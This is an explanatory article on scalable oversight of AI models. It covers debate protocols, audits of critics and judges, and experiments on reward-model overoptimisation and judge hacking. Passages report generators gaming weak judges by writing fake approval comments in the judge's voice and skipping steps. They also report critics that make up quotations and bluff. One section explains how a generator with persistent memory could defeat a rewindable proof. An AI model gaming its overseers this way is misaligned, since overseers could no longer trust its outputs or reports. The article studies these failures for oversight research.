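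Guan and colleagues tested the resources needed on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier, modelled on the judge in the 2018 debate paper, that predicts a digit from six visible pixels. It was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation ran the classifier on between 2^8 (256) and 2^26 (about 67 million) views of one image and checked whether more than half of the predictions were a given digit.

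To keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion, the judge needed a median of about 76 oracle queries at most sizes and 80 at the largest. The number of queries hardly changed with size because robustness was nearly constant. Typically, about 31% of the answers had to be wrong to produce a false result, so the chance of 76 queries all missing a wrong answer is about 0.69^76, which is below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the judge took 12% as long as running the computation directly. The generator took about 60 times as long.

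The experiment shows that the protocol runs and how the resources it needs grow, but it was an easy case. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which the computation was already fairly robust. The generator was honest in the reported runs, so the assurance against cheating comes from the proof, not the experiment. They also point out that a judge could estimate a simple majority without a generator by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers than take a majority, or when later questions depend on earlier answers.

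### Memory that survives the rewind

The guarantee fails if a cheating generator can store anything outside the saved state. For example, a generator that falsely reports a majority can use a notes file that survives the rewind to look up what the judge has already asked. It can then give the oracle's true answer whenever the judge samples one, and still supply totals that support the false result. Because it never has to commit to one record, there may be no fixed set of wrong answers for the judge to find by sampling.

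Many AI agents have files, web access or a long-term memory, and a builder would have to reset or cut off all of these. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random choices. A company that uses a model only through another firm's service usually can't check any of this, so it would have to rely on the provider's word or on a protocol with a cryptographic fingerprint.

Guan and colleagues suggest being wary of cryptography here because its security depends on certain problems being hard to solve, and AI is putting such assumptions under growing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve, and a faster algorithm, built on those results, for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Ideally, a check on very capable models would not depend on their being unable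 to solve a mathematical problem.

| Protocol | Needs an honest model? | Main conditions | Needs cryptography? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Yes | An honest debater can find the flaw | No |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Yes | A complete argument that people could check, and limited sensitivity to their judgements | No |
| Prover-estimator debate | Yes | A few subclaims per round that the generator can answer, and a stable argument | No |
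| Robust computation, fast version | No | A known level of robustness | Yes |
| Robust computation, slower versions | No | A known level of robustness | No |
| Polynomial oracle | No | An oracle that a low-degree polynomial describes | Yes |
| Rewindable proof | No | A known level of robustness, and a generator with no memory outside the saved state | No |

### Few prompts are known to be robust

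The protocols that don't need an honest model look best in the table, but builders can rarely meet their conditions. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust. They argue, reasonably, that many should be, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistaken judgement can overturn isn't worth much. They suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

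Redundancy helps against random mistakes, but much less against a generator that chooses where to cheat. Suppose a result requires 1,000 answers to be yes. The generator can change the result by falsifying one answer, or 0.1% of the total. With nine copies of each question and a majority vote, it has to falsify five answers out of 9,000, which is only 0.06%, so the computation is slightly less robust than before.

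For many important prompts, a single flaw, such as a loophole in a lease or a security hole in a program, can ruin the whole answer. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023).

Most prompts also lack the written procedure that these proofs start from. Nobody can tell how robust a computation is without knowing which questions it includes and how the answers combine. The MNIST computation specifies both, but no such procedure exists for writing a good history of the Suez Canal. Chen and colleagues list this case, where the judge has no description of the computation, as future work.

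A builder can sometimes make a statement robust by weakening it. "Every claim in this encyclopaedia matches its source" is fragile because one wrong claim makes it false. The builder could instead state that at least 99% of the claims match their sources, and test that with 300 random checks, which will probably find an error if the statement is false. The builder has to finalise the text before sampling starts, but doesn't need a special protocol. This would suit a large reference work, where a few errors are tolerable, but not the lease.

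For the lease and the program, debate is the more practical choice, even though its guarantees may not apply, because the critic has to find only one flaw and the judge has to check only that flaw. Debate also suits the curator's list. A critic with access to museum catalogues could object that the third artefact doesn't appear in any of them, and the judge could look up that one artefact.

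## Finding out whether a critic helps the judge

A critic with a museum catalogue would help the curator's judge only if it found real errors and the judge acted on them. A builder can test this before training anything, by having the judge mark answers as right or wrong when the builder already knows which they are. The test needs four conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and the generator's answer |
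| Consultancy | The same, plus the generator's defence of its answer |
| One critique | The question, the answer and one message from a critic |
| Full debate | The same, plus rebuttals from both sides |

Consultancy is a control, because any extra argument can change a verdict. If debate improves on the judge alone but not on consultancy, the judge may just have needed more explanation.

### Debates about a hidden text

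Early experiments often gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), only the debaters could read and quote from the story they were debating. People who judged these debates did better than people who heard from a single consultant. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that such debates between strong models also helped weaker model judges.

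*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and code, where the judge could see everything. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for an assigned answer. Debate was clearly better than having the judge answer without help only on tasks with a text hidden from the judge.

An assigned consultant is also an easy baseline to beat. It argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believes it will be only 50% accurate. A real generator defends the answer it chose, so a fair test should let the consultant choose its answer too. Researchers call this open consultancy.

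Much like those early debaters, a critic that can search a museum catalogue has information that the judge doesn't. This usually isn't true when the critic is reviewing a computer program, because the judge can read the program too.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the case without a hidden text. It used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model wrote the answers, another copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model judged. The critic could agree with the answer, so it didn't have to invent objections.

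The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. They first computed an F1 score for each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the judge is correct when it gives that verdict, and recall is the share of such answers it identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 over open consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

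| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

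The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not. The first pair has a range because the gain depended on the judge's instructions. Consultancy did better with simpler instructions, which halved debate's advantage. Adding a second independent consultant to that pair didn't significantly improve results, so the benefit of debate probably didn't come from extra computing alone.

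Macro-F1 can make a critic look more useful than it is. In the comments under their write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers explained that Opus 4.5 accepted every answer under consultancy. Since 60.8% of the answers were right, its accuracy was 60.8%, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378 because it never identified a wrong answer. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would be right less often but score about 0.49. A critic could therefore raise macro-F1 by nearly 0.12 by making the judge reject half the answers at random. The researchers accepted that differences in how readily judges say "correct" might explain their results.

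The error rates suggest that at least part of the gain is real. In the three pairs that improved, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the rate at which they rejected right ones stayed roughly the same. If judges had just been rejecting more answers at random, they would have rejected more right ones too. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones if the verdicts will later serve as rewards, because rewarding a wrong answer makes it more common.

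### A better critic and a judge that checks

In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at writing them, solving 60–74% of problems but telling right answers from wrong ones 76–91% of the time. Where debate would help could be predicted from whether the critic's verdicts were better than those the judge reached alone, but not from this generation-verification gap. The critic had no such lead over the judge in the gpt-oss pair and a lead of only 0.7 points in the weaker Qwen pair. Solving ability is also a poor guide when choosing a critic. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the programming problems and Qwen3-4B only 52%, yet they were almost equally good at spotting wrong solutions.

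The judge also has to test what the critic tells it. Elasky and colleagues describe a case where it did so successfully. The problem was to build a tree, a network without loops, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. For a tree with n nodes, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the generator's program didn't enforce this limit. Without the critic, the judge retraced the sample cases, filled in a table of checks and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the limit and gave a case that broke the program: three nodes and a total of 3, when the minimum is 5. The judge worked through the case and rejected the program.

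In the gpt-oss pair, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge again wrote a table of checks, but its row for zero relied on a special case that wasn't in the code, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection. A one-line trace with zero as the input would have confirmed the error.

Both conditions held in the three pairs that improved and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The three pairs that improved were also the most capable, and Elasky and colleagues later described the split as a capability threshold for the judge. The results from these five pairs are consistent with all of these explanations.

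When given a critique, the three successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic, so a builder could have dropped the judge and used the critic's verdict. The main reason to keep a separate judge is that the critic might be untrustworthy, but none of the critics in this experiment were told to mislead. A builder worried about that would need a separate test, for example one in which some critics are told to defend wrong answers.

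Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases, so one critique gave the same benefit with less compute. The result may not hold in training, because extra rounds helped a deliberately weakened judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with one true claim in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the claims in three short turns. The study covers 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by models.

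People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The people who read debates started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half of all participants to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed, and had written the false claims to fit these beliefs. More than half of the debate group's 16-point gain only brought it up to chance, and people still chose the false claim 42% of the time after the debate. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. With about a hundred people in each group, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The study is decent evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but it doesn't show that people become reliable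 judges.

Models began from a very different position. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers had not planted any belief in them.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Most of these models were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate, so the paper's title alone isn't a good reason to replace a model judge with a person. The facts were probably in the models' training data, which left little for the debate to add.

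Gemma is the most worrying case for a system with a weak judge. It is a small model, and its judging went from fairly good to no better than chance when it read arguments from a much stronger model, so a builder can't assume that debate is harmless.

The researchers also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but did not significantly change it for the other three large models. Some models can therefore correct an assigned belief. The others may only have been following their instructions, which were to answer from the assigned point of view unless the debate gave strong enough reasons to revise it.

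Adding judges improved accuracy more for people than for models. Combining people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. For models, no form of voting significantly improved accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

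### Judges that already lean towards an answer

The human judges in the 2023 experiment began each debate with no strong opinion. In a working system, the judge usually sees the generator's answer first and may know that the generator is usually right.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed 106 people GPT-4's answers to two-option questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and told them the answers were correct most of the time. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. On average, this made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Half the participants also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but they were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4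 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by always accepting its answer.

Deference may also explain why people did better than their unreliable assistant in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about exam questions and found that people did best when they didn't talk to the assistant at all. Somebody who answers the questions they know and copies the assistant on the rest would show this pattern, and would beat the assistant without evaluating any of its arguments. People may also just have talked longer when the questions were harder. But if copying explains the advantage, it will disappear once the assistant knows everything the person knows.

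Style can influence judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early piece of information meant to bias how people read the rest. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that had used a trick. The average trick would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only debates that had already swayed at least one of six model judges.

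Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order throughout. That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. A test should show the judge each debate in both orders.

Letting the judge look up a few facts can make its verdicts worse. Suppose a critic falsely claims that the curator's third artefact is a forgery, and adds, truthfully, that the museum once bought several forgeries. A judge with a single search might confirm the statement about the museum and then believe the critic about the artefact. It might also treat a true claim as refuted because the source doesn't mention it. The judge should use its searches to check the statement that would decide the verdict,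 and the search tool should distinguish "contradicted" from "not found".

All of these experiments used free-form debate, whose limits Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The models argue in ordinary prose, without the rules that prover-estimator debate uses to deal with flaws nobody can find, so poor results are only weak evidence against the formal protocols.

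### Letting the models settle the disagreement

A debater with a fixed position has to keep defending it even after seeing a better argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement. Two consultants start with different answers to a question. In each turn, they identify the crux (the premise or step their disagreement depends on), and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

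The experiment tested the method on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger consultant's answer | 64.6% |

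Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate did no better than picking one of the two consultants' answers at random. A builder who knew which consultant was stronger could have beaten both methods on average by always accepting that consultant's answer. The result also depended on which models were the consultants. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution reached 56.5%, less than the 59.3% from two consultants who didn't interact. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it reached 67.6%, which beat even the stronger consultant alone.

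The judge had almost no influence on these results. The consultants nearly always agreed in the end, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether it was right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. The method is best seen as a way to get a better answer from two models, and a builder would still need another way to check it. The researchers also assume that the consultants are honest. If both start with the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to resolve, and the test left out such questions. With a stronger judge, debate did about 3 points better than disagreement resolution.

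### A short audit

A builder can test a critic in six steps:

1. Collect several hundred answers to prompts like those the system will face, about half of them wrong. With 100 wrong answers, of which the judge accepts 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so a real improvement of 7 points could go unnoticed. With 400 it is 2.3 points.
2. Have the judge mark every answer alone, with a consultant, with one critique and with a full debate. Let the critic agree when it finds no fault, and show each debate in both orders.
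3. Count the wrong answers the judge accepts and the right answers it rejects, and keep the two figures separate.
4. Score the critic's own verdicts on the same answers. If they are no better than the judge's verdicts alone, try another critic. If the judge with a critique is no better than the critic, the judge is useful only as protection against a dishonest critic.
5. Read a sample of transcripts to see whether the judge tested the objections. Include some false objections, which it should reject.
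6. Choose the cheapest condition that lowers the number of wrong answers accepted without rejecting many more right ones, and repeat the audit whenever a model or its instructions change.

For the first step, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, code and Lojban. Experts have described or marked the errors in many of the flawed solutions, so a builder can also check whether the critic found the actual error. This matters because a judge that rejects a bad proof over an imaginary mistake reaches the right verdict but may misjudge the next proof.

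For the curator's system, a builder could take lists of catalogued artefacts and replace one artefact in half of the lists with an invented one. The test should also include some of the generator's own inventions, which may be harder to spot, once somebody has looked them up to confirm they don't exist. This would measure how well the judge catches nonexistent artefacts, but not how well it tells a dull exhibition from an interesting one, because there is no answer key for that.

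## Training a model on a judge's verdicts, with and without a critic

An audit tests the judge on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers, and the judge's mistakes influence how. Suppose the generator writes 100 lists for the curator, of which 60 contain only real artefacts and 40 include an invented one. The judge accepts 54 of the real lists and 8 of the others, so about 13% of the lists it accepts are bad. That might be acceptable if the judge were only filtering answers. But say those 8 lists got through because they cited made-up catalogue numbers, which the judge never looks up. Training makes these numbers more common, until nearly every list with an invented artefact has them. The same judge that used to reject 80% of the bad lists now accepts almost all of them.

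Picking the best of several answers exploits the same mistakes, but only among answers the generator already writes. Training can continue for thousands of steps and reach answers the generator would almost never have written at the start.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage for both methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models. The large reward model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose at first and later fell while the smaller model's score was still rising.

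The researchers measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the answers the generator now writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward (set to zero at the start) followed these curves:

R = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

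Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly exploitation cancels them. Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the reward from picking would peak at d = 2, or about 150 answers per prompt, and return to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. With a worse reward model, β is larger and the decline starts sooner.

Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. Penalizing divergence, the usual safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Adding labels brings diminishing returns. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best achievable quality grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. When the number of labels is the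 limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies quality by only about 1.4.

### Training against an ordinary chat model

Many developers use a chat model's verdict instead of a reward model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic with judges that saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. The table shows results for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps, measured on problems outside the training set.

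| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B as judge | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Answer key | 33% → 32% | |

The answer key didn't help this generator either, so the judges didn't cause its failure to improve, though they probably caused the two falls in accuracy. A larger generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points from the answer key and at most 4 points on average from any judge at any stage.

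The accepted errors were often ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The generator correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave this solution a score of 0.82 out of 1.

A judge's size is a poor guide to how well it will resist being fooled during training. Wang compared three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families. At the start, their AUROC scores for telling right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. After 100 steps of training, they accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the small generator's wrong answers. Across all 12 pairings of generator and judge, judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start tended to be fooled less after training. Wang could not establish whether the difference in ability between generator and judge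 also matters, partly because nearly all the judges were at least as large as the generator.

Training can go wrong even faster when one model is both generator and judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model trained on its own verdicts went from passing 72% of its answers to passing 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at only about 20%. A panel of three other model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong ones.

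The experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason normally and got 84% of problems right, the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points. A judge can overrate only wrong answers, so the risk is greatest on prompts the generator usually fails, which is where a builder most needs a reliable judge. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, which had reduced false acceptances in earlier tests, the model trained with its verdicts as the reward did not learn to get wrong answers past it.

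### Retraining the judge on attempts to fool it

A builder could also keep improving the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They began each round by training a judge on solutions from earlier rounds, labelled as correct or incorrect. A prompt told the generator to play either a helpful role, which earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the judge, or a sneaky role, which earned reward for wrong solutions that did.

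The sneaky generator needed more and more training steps to fool the judge, and its errors became subtler. The helpful generator became more accurate, and people given 45 seconds per solution became better at checking its work. A generator trained only to get the right answer was even more accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people struggled to follow them. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy given up for readable solutions a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding this tax by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

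The judge needed correct labels in every round, so the method can't be used directly on prompts without them. It worked when the judge was trained with about a thousandth of the generator's compute, but a judge the same size as the generator did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge that resembles it.

### A frozen judge and a critic that trains

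Google DeepMind's study of August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did without correct labels in its main training runs. The judge never changed. The researchers gave it a critic instead, and trained the critic alongside the generator. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. For each problem, the procedure was:

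1. The generator, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. A copy of the same model, prompted to act as critic, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. It can also reason privately for as long as it likes.
3. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
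4. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training uses both rewards to update the one model that plays both roles.

The researchers compared this with two alternatives. In one, there was no critic and the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the reward came from an answer key, which set an approximate ceiling. In the runs with a judge, they used the answer key only for measurement. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

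As in other forms of debate, the critic gains whatever the generator loses. With training, the critic can also learn how to explain an error to this particular judge.

Users never see the critic because, as the team explains in a blog post about the study, only the generator's first answer is kept after training. The team compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and accepts that the critic may lie as long as the generator's answers improve.

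### Measuring whether the judge still works

The judge is frozen, so any change in its performance comes from changes in the text it reads. The researchers tracked its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four combinations of verdict and truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The table applies it to an invented example with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, before and after the generator learns to exploit the judge.

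| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 70 | 75 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 20 | 5 |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| MCC | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The generator's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95, although it solves no more problems than before. The judge's accuracy falls by only 10 points, because most answers are correct and the judge accepts all of those. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, falls by almost half. The researchers defined reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training.

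### A higher peak that lasts

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily. The generator's accuracy on new problems rose, peaked and then declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The peaks were 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the answer key. The performance gap recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

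The 45% is rough because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were one point higher or lower, the figure would be 37% or 57%. The other two figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, which had different word limits or instructions. The researchers estimate a 99.9% chance that the critic gives the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

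Two points is a modest gain, but comparing peaks makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice. The researchers used an answer key to find the peak. Someone without a key would see only the judge's score, which is still rising when accuracy begins to fall, and would probably stop training too late. The exact stopping point matters much less if accuracy stays near its peak, so the plateau is more useful than the extra two points.

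The plateau took longer to reach. To keep the two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions.

They also found that exploiting a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Training with the answer key produced much higher reward on training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller when training with a judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each. If so, training on a few prompts with an exploitable judge could give a generator habits that it then uses on all prompts.

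### What the generator and the critic learned

Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as if the solution had already been approved. About 90% of its answers included such comments by 30% of the way through training. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and called some problems flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial.

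With a critic, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem, but it did not develop the other habits. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. It also raised quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these rarely won a majority of the votes. In most runs its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because agreeing with the generator lowered its reward.

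Rewards also overrode the generator's instructions. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but eventually reached a similar peak, with or without a critic. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired a hidden aim in earlier training might not give it up as easily as an instruction in a prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. With this judge, one critique worked better than none, and letting the generator reply to the critique worked better still. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single critique. Adding the reply did not help the normal judge, similar to what Elasky and colleagues found without training.

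### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can also win by misleading the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every prompt. The judge apparently mistook length for substance, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its critique to a finished solution, while the generator has to prepare for any objection. The researchers think debate training will probably end in judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

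Word limits prevented the collapse, but they make subtle errors harder to explain. They also did not make the critic honest. It used bold type and capitals and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. At the highest limit tested, 150 words, the critic sometimes dominated the game, although the generator's accuracy remained stable.

The weakened judge was easy to deceive. The critic made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the generator could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own. This extra round still improved the verdicts, even though neither side argued as the researchers had hoped.

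This is tolerable if the builder discards the critic after training, but it is a problem if the builder wants to show the critic's objections to users, because the critic has learned to bluff. The same model serves as both critic and generator, so the generator that users receive has also practised bluffing. The study did not test whether this affects its behaviour on other tasks.

To see whether the critic could do better, the researchers trained it separately, using correct labels and solutions from a frozen generator. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or its votes too noisy, so a builder with a capable critic may gain more from a better judge than from training the critic further.

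Several alternatives did no better than training without a critic:

- Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster reward hacking, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.
- Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the later decline was steeper. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.
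- In preliminary runs, allowing draws or using a critic that did not train gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

The judge's task also removed part of debate's theoretical advantage. In the formal protocols, the judge only has to check one disputed step. Here it ruled on the final answer, which can be right even if the solution contains a mistake. So a judge that had confirmed a mistake might still have had to solve the whole problem.

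### Why two similar experiments came out differently

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its experiment with a similar one that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran at about the same time. Their generator also became more accurate, but their critic increasingly exploited the judge. The critic condemned solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were right, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

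Accuracy could probably still rise because training compared several answers to the same problem, so attacks that lower every score equally don't change the update. A rubric judge's uniform mistakes cancel out in the same way. Learning stops once the judge rejects every answer, because all the scores are then equal.

The setups differed in ways that could explain the critic's behaviour. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, so they limited it to 768 tokens of reasoning to leave room for improvement. Their critic could also write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times DeepMind's longest word limit. As a generator improves, a critic finds fewer real errors to report and can gain more by inventing them. The results came from one run per method, so chance may also have played a part.

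Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) asked whether the critic needs to improve at all. They did not train any model. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the generator picked its best of n solutions and the critic its most damaging of m critiques. In a pool of N solutions, where rank N is the best, the chance that the best of n random draws is the solution with rank i is

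(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected in one draw and an 18% chance in ten. Increasing the number of draws, n, therefore has a similar effect to stronger optimisation, without a training run.

The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 questions about programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. On puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Choosing more damaging critiques had no detectable effect on accuracy in any of the three areas. Letting the generator reply helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on Lean proofs.

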